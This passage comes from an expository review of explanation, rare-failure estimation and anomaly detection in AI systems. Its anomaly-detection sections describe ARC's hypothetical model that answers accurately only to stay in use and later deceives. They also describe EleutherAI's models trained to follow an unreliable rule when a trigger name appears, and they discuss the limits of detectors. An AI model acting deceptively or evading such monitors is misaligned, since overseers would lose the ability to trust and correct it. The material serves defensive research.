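Winikoff tested explanations from the goal-tree algorithm on people and analysed 104 responses. Participants read about two imaginary systems, a pancake-making robot and an uncrewed search-and-rescue aircraft, with three situations for each. One group read full explanations of what the system did, another read contrastive explanations, and a third read none.

On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was significantly higher with contrastive explanations (3.5) than with full ones (3.0). The same was true for the aircraft (3.67 and 3.17). With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the aircraft, so full explanations did no better than none, and contrastive explanations did not do significantly better. (Another passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but both are below those for no explanation.) In two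 situations, people who read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none.

Winikoff thinks the full explanations may have been too long or complex. In two of the aircraft situations, the full explanation also mistakenly mentions a task to guide a rescuer, when the aircraft's task was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave this out, which may partly explain why people trusted the aircraft more after reading them.

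At the end, all the participants compared the two explanations of each action and said which they preferred.

| Action | Contrastive explanation | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
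| Aircraft flies towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Aircraft gives supplies to a rescuer | It is with the rescuer and has the supplies, which it had not yet delivered | No clear preference |
| Aircraft flies towards the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | No clear preference |

Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation disappoints people when they never considered its foil. The spatula explanation shows why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake. Someone who wonders why the robot flipped the pancake at all needs to know that the first side was ready, which the contrastive version leaves out. That version also doesn't mention tossing, so readers could not tell what the contrast was.

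The charging station example fits this suggestion even better, although Winikoff doesn't discuss it. The foil was charging the battery, and the aircraft couldn't do that until it reached the station. But most people would probably wonder why it was going to a charging station instead of guiding the rescuer, as it had agreed to do. Only the full explanation gives the reason, which is that its battery was low. Winikoff didn't ask participants which foil they had in mind, so this interpretation is plausible but untested.

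### What counts as help

Trust, preference, understanding and skill don't always go together. Contrastive explanations raised trust in the aircraft even though people didn't clearly prefer them in any of the three situations. In the exercise study, how much people learned didn't correlate with how competent they felt. People who scored higher on feeling connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, followed its wrong suggestions somewhat more often (r = 0.22) but didn't learn more.

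The evidence that contrast improves understanding is weaker. Winikoff asked people whether they understood how the system had made its decision, and contrastive explanations scored significantly higher in only one of the six situations (p = 0.04). Even if contrast had no effect, six independent tests would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result. The study also relied on people's own reports, and people can believe they understand a system when they don't.

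A better test is whether people can predict what the system will do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) asked participants to estimate an AI's predictions, and compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation with no explanation. A *point* counterfactual gives one changed value, such as "at 40% battery, the rover would have taken the flat road". An *interval* counterfactual gives a range, such as "at any level from 40% to 100%". Only the interval version significantly improved understanding. This makes sense for the rover, because an operator given only the single value wouldn't know what the rover would do at 70%.

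Which measure matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who will later have to decide alone needs skill, while an engineer needs to predict the system. Higher trust is a gain only if the system deserves it. Winikoff's imaginary systems always behaved sensibly, so more trust was appropriate, but the same explanations might raise trust in a system that behaves badly. Whether the ground is dry or wet, "because the sensor read dry" correctly explains why the rover took the slope, and an operator might find it equally reassuring in both cases.

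### Ways to find the foil

The most direct remedy is to ask, "Rather than what?", but language models have tended not to ask such questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The study used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did not focus on why-questions.

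Training can change this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for each clarifying question according to how much the user's reply helps:

reward = log(likelihood of the correct answer with the reply / likelihood without it).

The reward is log 3 if the reply raises the likelihood from 0.3 to 0.9, and log 1, or 0, if it makes no difference. Asking the rover's operator "Rather than what?" would score well, while asking about the operator's job probably wouldn't. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains models on simulated users who want a particular image but leave out some details. The models learned to ask much better questions, and the improvement carried over to real people.

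Asking people which alternative they have in mind has drawbacks. In the exercise study, some people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, so the system knew their foil exactly. They learned no more than people who saw a predicted foil, and they felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI. But they had to commit to a choice 14 times and then read why the AI's choice was better. Someone who has already asked "why?" may not mind answering one short question.

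Another option is to answer for every plausible foil. This works well for the rover, which has only two other actions, but the answer grows with the number of foils, and a language model choosing its next word has tens of thousands of alternatives. For the agent that fetched its own staff card on the way to the kitchen, Winikoff's rule for unstated foils keeps all six factors, so the explanation gets no shorter.

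When there are too many foils to cover, an explainer can guess one and name it, as Buçinca and colleagues did with "many people would choose resistance training". If the guess is wrong, the person can see that and ask again. This seems the best default for most systems, because it requires no extra effort from the person when the guess is right and avoids the problem in the spatula example, where readers couldn't tell what the contrast was.

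A longer dialogue could also find out what the person already knows, which matters even when the foil is clear. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who asks Alice why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome" is a good answer if Bob can infer that she spent time in the sun. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, he will still be puzzled, although the foil (an untanned Alice) is the same.

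So far, the evidence for dialogue is discouraging. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had 306 people judge loan applications, most of them with explanations from an AI, given either on a dashboard or through conversation. The paper's test found no support for the hypothesis that conversation improves understanding, although the abstract reports that it did. People who talked to an agent based on GPT-4 were significantly worse than the dashboard group at identifying which features most influenced the AI's predictions. They also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34, and were less likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI disagreed. However, a loan decision has only two outcomes, so the study doesn't test whether dialogue helps find out which alternative a person has in mind, which might be its most important use.

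A conversation can also leave a misunderstanding in place. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants tried to answer questions using an explanation that didn't always contain the answer. An early version of the conversational explainer then offered them more suitable explanations, but didn't point out that the first one didn't support what they had inferred. An operator who hears "because the sensor read dry" and concludes that the ground is dry has also inferred something the explanation doesn't support, and more explanations won't necessarily correct the mistake.

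## Estimating rare failures and detecting abnormal cases

An explanation such as "because the sensor read dry" does not show how often the reading is wrong. Measuring that requires counting failures, which is hard when they are rare.

A *low-probability case* is one that seldom occurs under the conditions of use. An *abnormal case* departs from the usual pattern, either in its input or in how the system handles it. A case can be one without being the other. The rover may seldom set out with its battery at exactly 11%, but its second line handles that level like any other from 10% to 39%. Now suppose a language model drives the rover and one day copies the route from a file instead of using the sensor. The battery is at 25%, the sensor reads dry and the rover takes the slope, as it has many times before. Only the reason for taking the slope is unusual, and a count of failures would not include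 this case because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Counting failures

Suppose that the rover takes a wet slope on a false dry reading once in 10,000 trips on average. If the trips are independent, the chance that a test of 1,000 trips shows no failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

About 90% of such tests would therefore find nothing wrong.

An engineer who has seen no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. To be 95% confident that a rover's rate is below 1 in 10,000 trips, the engineer needs enough trips without a failure that a rover with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing them all. This takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 trips, which is more than eight years at ten trips a day. In general, n trips without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. A single failure in the 30,000 trips would raise the limit to about 1 in 6,300.

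Proof can't always replace this counting, because hardware wears out. Kölbl (2022), in *Causal Analysis and Repair of Systems*, notes that safety standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicles, recommend arguing that a violation is improbable enough to accept. To make this argument, an engineer needs a list of all the ways the system can fail, not just one counterexample from a model checker, because each adds to the total probability.

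### Making failures common

A simulator can avoid the need for most of those trips. Suppose the fault is a false dry reading on wet ground with the battery between 10% and 39%, and an engineer simulates 100 trips, forcing the fault in half of them. The rover fails in all 50 by taking the wet slope. The fault has probability 0.0001 in reality but 0.5 in the simulation, so each failure should count as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 instead of 1. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

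Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. In general, we draw n cases from a distribution q that makes failures common, and weight each one by how likely it is under the real distribution p:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the engineer tosses a coin to decide whether to force the fault on each trip, the number of faults will vary, and the estimate will typically be off by about 10%. Ordinary trips would give the same precision only after about a million of them.

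The engineer learns nothing new here, because the fault always leads to a failure and its probability was already known. The method is useful when we know how often a fault occurs but not what happens next. If a tilt sensor stopped the rover in time on 40 of the 50 trips, the estimate would fall to 1 in 50,000. The weights still depend on the fault's probability of 0.0001, which has to come from observation. If the simulator leaves out frost, the estimate will also leave out any failures that frost causes.

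### Rare outputs of a language model

Language models have no known list of faults to trigger, so estimating how often they fail also requires finding the inputs that cause failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested several methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or Python code, and the methods had to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest score. For each model and kind of input, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

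Two of the methods use importance sampling. One makes each input token more or less likely according to how much it tends to raise the target's score. It treats every position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match. The other takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score.

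*Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) records the network's final activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for inputs that cause the rare failure. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, so n records give n² combinations.

The same method works on the rover's logbook. Suppose that in 1,000 trips without a failure, the battery was between 10% and 39% on 100 trips and the sensor misread wet ground as dry on one, but the two never coincided. Pairing every battery level with every sensor reading gives a million combinations, 100 of which would put the rover on a wet slope, so the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. This assumes that battery level and sensor errors are independent. If cold weather both drains the battery and frosts the sensor, the two will coincide more often and the estimate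 will be too low.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than ordinary sampling. The method that treats positions separately was best on the smaller models, and the random walk was best on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

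Researchers also hope to use the estimates in training, by adjusting a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this is much the same as *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train the model on them. A method that doesn't need such inputs might reduce failures that nobody has found.

The ranking of the methods depends on how one scores them. Wu and Hilton used the loss

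p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. Their own loss stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

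Parulekar and Liu also introduce a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000, we can find a condition that one case in ten meets, then a stricter one that a tenth of those cases meet, and so on. Multiplying the proportions from four stages gives 1 in 10,000, although each stage only requires estimating a probability of 1 in 10. They apply this method to the network's activations instead of its inputs.

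When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Importance sampling no longer came first, perhaps because its many estimates of zero were now scored without adjustment. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. QLD may therefore suit someone checking for a catastrophe better than someone who has to investigate every alarm.

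ARC has since tried to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's averages, correlations and higher-order statistics. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this calculation took as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. For any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695, estimating from that many samples is worse than guessing zero. For events 100 times rarer than that, the calculation had a relative error of less than 30%.

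This result is striking, but it comes from untrained networks with random weights. The method's guarantees don't extend to trained networks, and its most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A harmful answer from a chatbot is usually much longer than one token. Models also normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that an answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Small probabilities add up over a large deployment. If a million queries each have a probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%.

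A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know how dangerous the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability among n queries, p_max, roughly follows

−log p_max ≈ C n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so we would expect it to halve again with each further tenfold increase, giving 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. Their method fits the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extrapolates.

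The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

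To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, not the probability of any harmful answer. They also assume that queries in deployment will resemble those in the test. People who want to misuse a model are likely to break this assumption, because they will try something else when a query fails.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and collected each model's single most predictable answer, then 10,000 random ones. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

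| Model | Single answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling here too. They change the model's activations to make it more willing to help with harmful requests, and sample answers from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

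Because these estimates take less computation, they make it practical to test how much the wording of a request matters. Another model reworded each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Ten thousand ordinary samples can confirm the high estimates, but not a probability of one in a million. Ordinary sampling did produce harmful answers sooner for the rewordings with the highest estimated risk.

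An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a whole topic, and estimates for many wordings are more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. Their method needs access to the model's weights and uses another model to recognise harmful answers. They tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

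### Unusual inputs

Knowing that one trip in 10,000 will fail doesn't tell an operator whether to stop the trip that is about to start. *Out-of-distribution detection* tries to help by flagging inputs unlike those on which people trained or tested the system. One common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the new case, μ is the average of the normal cases, and Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

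Suppose the rover also measures the temperatures of the air and its battery, which usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is 1.6. If the air temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the battery temperature is 1.5 below, the distance is 4.7, although neither temperature is unusual by itself.

This score would flag the rover's first trip in a heatwave even if the rover drove well, but it would miss a false dry reading, because "25% and dry" is an ordinary input even when the ground is wet.

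### Unusual reasons

An alternative is to look for unusual processing inside the model, which Paul Christiano proposed in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In the main example, an AI system predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. But if a thief is going to swap the diamond for a good fake between two frames of video, the predicted picture will be the same. The method is to check whether the system made its prediction for the normal reason.

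Asking the same question might expose a deceptive model. Suppose a model gives accurate answers in training only because it calculates that this will keep it in use, and later gives a false answer when that serves its aims. ARC hopes a detector could flag the first false answer as abnormal, so that people could shut the model down and retrain it.

To test whether the normal reason applies to a new input, a program needs a precise description of that reason, so ARC concludes that the method requires a formal notion of explanation. ARC is looking for a *heuristic argument*, which treats quantities as independent until there is a reason not to and can change when new information comes in. This is weaker than a proof, but nobody expects to prove that a complicated network will keep predicting the same diamond from one moment to the next. QLD makes an independence assumption of this kind, and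 the layer-by-layer calculation by Wu and colleagues is a more developed example. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the hope that formalising such arguments would lead to a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. ARC regards causal scrubbing as another possible basis for such a definition.

ARC also outlines how a detector could use an explanation. Suppose that in training, the diamond appeared safe for three reasons. In 95% of cases nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9% guards stopped a thief, and in 0.1% somebody had tampered with the cameras. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of cases. The detector therefore checks every set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases, and accepts a new case only if all of those sets explain it. Every such set must include the absence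 of thieves and the guards' intervention, but it can omit tampering. The detector therefore accepts a foiled theft and flags tampering, even though nobody labelled tampering as bad.

### Objections to the plan

If guards had stopped a thief in only 0.5% of the training cases, and nobody had tried to steal the diamond in 99.4%, the detector could leave out the guards as well. It would flag a foiled theft just as it flags tampering. ARC considers such false alarms a serious problem because a capable AI system may well find good new ways to protect the diamond.

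One reply is that a false alarm may be acceptable if it only means that a person looks at the case. ARC also suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When guards stop a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately. A detector could therefore accept new ways of keeping the diamond safe, as long as the sensors still agree because the diamond is there. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it has a better account of explanation.

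A more basic objection is that some of what a network does has no further explanation inside it. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text did. A program that looks for explanations has to treat many such facts as given, or it will never finish. But if it also treats "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as given, it will miss the deception that ARC wants to detect. It is hard to see what general rule would separate the two. ARC says there is a good chance that finding the explanations is impossible, by this plan or any other.

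Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the rover's dusty sensor. The three-line rule handles a false dry reading exactly as it handles a true one, so nothing abnormal happens inside it. ARC's plan depends on a model that represents the difference between a diamond and a fake, but the rover represents only the sensor reading, not the ground.

### Testing simpler detectors

Other researchers have built detectors without a formal theory. The research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as they can when a prompt begins with "Alice" and follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob". The detector is meant to flag when a model is following the "Bob" rule.

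Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors could do this just by recognising the name, so they used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to find the Bob-like answers among hard questions. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, in nearly every set of questions.

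The usual measure of a detector is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the averages for non-arithmetic questions were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5.

These best results came from detectors that could also study the unlabelled test questions. Detectors that saw only normal examples did somewhat worse, and normal examples are all a detector has when it must catch an abnormal case the first time it occurs. No detector worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

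It is also unclear whether analyzing mechanisms helps. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods based on how the network produces its answer did not consistently beat methods based only on its activations. Scoring cases in batches worked better than scoring them one at a time, but the first abnormal case may do harm before there are enough of them to form a batch.

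Abnormal cases were common in these experiments, but in practice they may be very rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 90% of abnormal cases but wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. Out of a million cases, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 50,000, so only about one alarm in 560 will be real. A detector for rare cases therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate or a quick way to check each alarm.

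## Explaining improbable and abnormal events

When a rare failure happens, people ask why. Sometimes the circumstances made it almost certain. At other times it was unlikely even given everything that led up to it, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can explain such an event.

Suppose that on wet ground the rover's sensor reads dry 1% of the time, that frost raises this to 20%, and that the rest is pure chance, so a frosty sensor in exactly the same state could give either reading. One morning the sensor is frosty, the ground is wet and the battery is at 25%. The sensor reads dry, and the rover takes the slope. Even with the frost, a correct reading was four times as likely as a dry one. Does the frost still explain the dry reading?

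### Explanations that leave the outcome unlikely

Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological model, held that an explanation must give its outcome a probability above 0.5, as Sober reports in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. On this view, improbable events can't be explained. Michael Scriven's 1959 example of paresis counts against this. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, but a doctor who says that a patient has paresis because of untreated syphilis still seems to have explained it.

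Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon concluded that an explanation can leave the event it explains unlikely. If two parents each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of variant B, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting two copies of A. When a child does, the ordinary process of inheritance explains it. Jeffrey and Salmon also held that such an explanation can be as good as one that makes its outcome probable. Michael Strevens disputes this second claim. Salmon points out that philosophers who think we explain an event by showing that it had to happen have almost always assumed determinism.

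Railton (1978) kept the deduction in Hempel's model but changed its conclusion. As Lewis describes the result, an explanation of a chance event consists of a deduction from laws and particular facts that the event had a certain chance, high or low, and a separate statement that the event happened. For example, a radon-222 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days, so it has about a 0.75% chance of decaying within the next hour. If it does, the explanation derives the 0.75% from the laws of physics and adds that the atom decayed. Similarly, the explanation of the dry reading is that the frost and the workings of the sensor gave a 20% chance of such a reading, and that the sensor then read dry.

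Lewis prefers this account partly because Hempel made the correctness of a probabilistic explanation depend on what people know. On Hempel's view, an explanation could be correct given what we know now but incorrect if we knew more. Lewis replies that ignorance can only make an explanation *seem* correct.

### Chance and contrast

Lewis thinks that chance events have explanations, but that nothing explains why a chance process led to one outcome rather than another. His argument goes like this:

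1. To explain why one outcome occurred rather than another, we have to cite something in its causal history that would not have been in the history of the other.
2. A chance process can lead to either outcome from the same history.
3. The history that the other outcome would have had is therefore no different from the actual one.
4. So there is nothing to cite.

The frost would have been there whichever reading the sensor gave, so on this argument it helps to explain why the sensor read dry but not why it read dry rather than wet. Lewis would say the same whatever the probabilities, even if the frost had made a dry reading 99% likely.

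*The Explanation of Chance Events* argues that the distinction leaves part of the puzzle unsolved, because even a chance event with a good explanation still happens for no reason, in one sense, if its chance of happening when it did was fixed at some earlier time.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls Lewis's position an untenable compromise. He argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain why they happened rather than the alternatives.

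Part of this reply concerns the first premise. *The demand for contrastive explanations* (Elzein, 2018) describes the issue as a choice between looking for different histories and looking for different causes. If someone wants a beer but also wants to stay sober, and their choice is a matter of chance, both wishes are in the history whatever they do. But if they order a beer, the wish for beer caused the choice, and if they don't, the wish to stay sober caused it. The frost is a clearer case. It would have been in the history of a wet reading but would hardly have been a cause of one, because it made a wet reading less likely.

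Lewis's conclusion therefore depends on how we read his account. In Lipton's restatement, the frost qualifies because it would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton's own difference condition is stricter about the beer, since the wish to stay sober corresponds to the wish for beer. Elzein adds that, for Hitchcock, whether an explanation is good also depends on what the asker already knows. Anyone who didn't already know the entire history, such as an engineer who hadn't noticed the frost, would learn something from hearing about it.

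Hitchcock also gives a test in terms of probability. As Sober states it, a factor X is relevant to why E happened rather than A if

P(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | E or A).

We assume that one of the two happened and ask whether X changes the probability that it was E. Suppose the sensor is frosty on one wet trip in ten. Without knowing about the frost, we would give a dry reading a probability of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. Knowing about it raises this to 20%, so the frost is relevant.

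Whether frost explains the dry reading also depends on the foil. Suppose the sensor sometimes gives no reading, and frost raises the chance of this from 2% to 40%, and still raises the chance of a dry reading from 1% to 20%. Given that the sensor either read dry or gave no reading, the probability that it read dry is one in three with or without frost. The frost made a dry reading 20 times as likely, but it is irrelevant to why the sensor read dry rather than giving no reading.

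Sober objects that the test doesn't distinguish the fact from the foil. With a sensor that has only two readings, the frost passes the test when the sensor reads dry. But it also passes when the frosty sensor correctly reads wet, and "it read wet rather than dry because of the frost" is a bad explanation. Requiring the factor to raise the probability of the fact would rule this out, but Sober thinks that isn't enough either. If you toss a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails and it lands heads, using the fair coin made heads more likely, but it doesn't explain why the coin landed heads rather than tails.

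Sober therefore requires the explanation to make the fact more probable than the foil. On this view, untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, because Jones had no chance of getting it. It doesn't explain why Smith contracted paresis rather than escaping it. The frost doesn't explain why the sensor read dry rather than wet, because a wet reading was still more likely. An urn's mix of 20% green balls and 80% red ones explains why someone drew green rather than purple, but not why they drew green rather than red. A deterministic account of exactly how the hand moved would explain both contrasts.

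When there are only two possible outcomes, however, Sober's requirement brings back Hempel's threshold of 0.5. Frost would explain the contrast if it raised the chance of a dry reading to 51%, but would explain none of it at 49%. Two percentage points seem too few to make that much difference. Engineers have less reason to care about the threshold, since removing the frost would prevent most false readings in either case.

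They can also ask why the *chance* was 20% rather than 1%. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to this question, because the histories do differ in whether they contain frost. Asking about the chance also helps with a language model that picks its words partly at random and gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The software usually gets its random numbers from a fixed procedure, so a different random number may well explain why this run went wrong and the previous one didn't. But that explanation is of little use to a developer, who needs to know why the chance of a harmful answer was one in 10,000 rather than almost zero.

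Even a large rise in probability doesn't prove that a factor is a cause. Baier and colleagues report that philosophers widely agree that causes raise the probability of their effects, but warn that hidden correlations can produce misleading results. For example, cold weather could both drain the rover's battery and cause false readings. False readings would then be more common when the battery is low, even though the low charge doesn't cause them.

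### Why people cite the spark

Most events have many causes, and people usually mention only a few. A spark and oxygen both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton considers the idea that changes, rather than standing conditions, explain events, but points out that the same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. In a laboratory where sparks are routine and the equipment is supposed to keep oxygen out, people would blame the oxygen.

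The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people see the cause of an event as whichever necessary condition is abnormal in the circumstances. This fits well with contrastive explanation if the unstated foil is the normal case. For example, oxygen is present whether or not there is a fire, so it doesn't explain why there was a fire today rather than no fire, as usual.

"Abnormal" can mean rare or against the rules. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. If either had left the pens alone, there would have been no problem. Yet people tended to agree that the professor caused the problem (5.2 on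 a scale from 1 to 7) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8).

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) explain such results in two steps. Norms, which for them include statistical patterns and rules about what ought to happen, affect which alternatives seem relevant. People then judge causes by thinking about those alternatives. We readily imagine the professor obeying the rule, but have less reason to imagine the assistant not taking a pen.

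Hitchcock and Knobe argue that we don't need the idea of an actual cause to predict events or choose rationally, because general knowledge of what depends on what is enough. They look for its purpose in how norms shape people's judgements. If someone wants to stop the receptionist running out of pens, for instance, it makes sense to address the broken rule first.

### Ranking causes by normality

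In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) build norms into causal models. They discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. Her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been different or the neighbour had watered them, so a definition of causation based only on counterfactual dependence doesn't distinguish between the weather and the neighbour's inaction. But some philosophers say that the weather, and not the neighbour, caused the flowers to die, while others disagree.

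Halpern and Hitchcock start from the 2005 definition of actual cause and add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. To show that something is a cause, we still have to describe a situation in which it is different and the outcome doesn't happen, but that situation must now be at least as normal as what actually happened. Causes also come in degrees, and the strongest cause is the one with the most normal situation of this kind. People who agree on the equations can therefore still disagree about the cause, because they rank the situations differently.

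*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), which presents an earlier version of this approach, applies it to a patient in a hospital with 100 doctors. A higher rank means a less normal situation:

| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned, and none treats the patient | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats the patient | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned, but nobody treats the patient | 2 |
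| One doctor is assigned, but another treats the patient | 3 |

Suppose the assigned doctor forgets and the patient stays ill, which has rank 2. If the assigned doctor had treated the patient, the rank would have been 1, so that doctor's omission is a cause. If one of the other 99 doctors had stepped in, the rank would have been 3, so their omissions are not causes. This solves the many absences problem and gives the right answer about Clover, the Queen and the sour milk, but the modeller still has to supply the ranking.

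On the rover's frosty trip, the false reading and the low battery both made a difference, so both count as causes. The false reading ranks higher because a correct reading would have made the situation more normal, while a battery level of 60% would have left it about as normal as before, with the sensor still wrong.

A common objection is that this mixes blame with causation. If we call the professor a cause because the professor broke a rule, we may only be saying who is at fault. Other experiments strengthen the objection, because they suggest that breaking a rule can affect causal judgements even when the rule has nothing to do with the outcome.

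Blame can't fully explain these judgments, though. Hitchcock and Knobe also described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both do, people tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, even though nobody thinks a wire is morally at fault.

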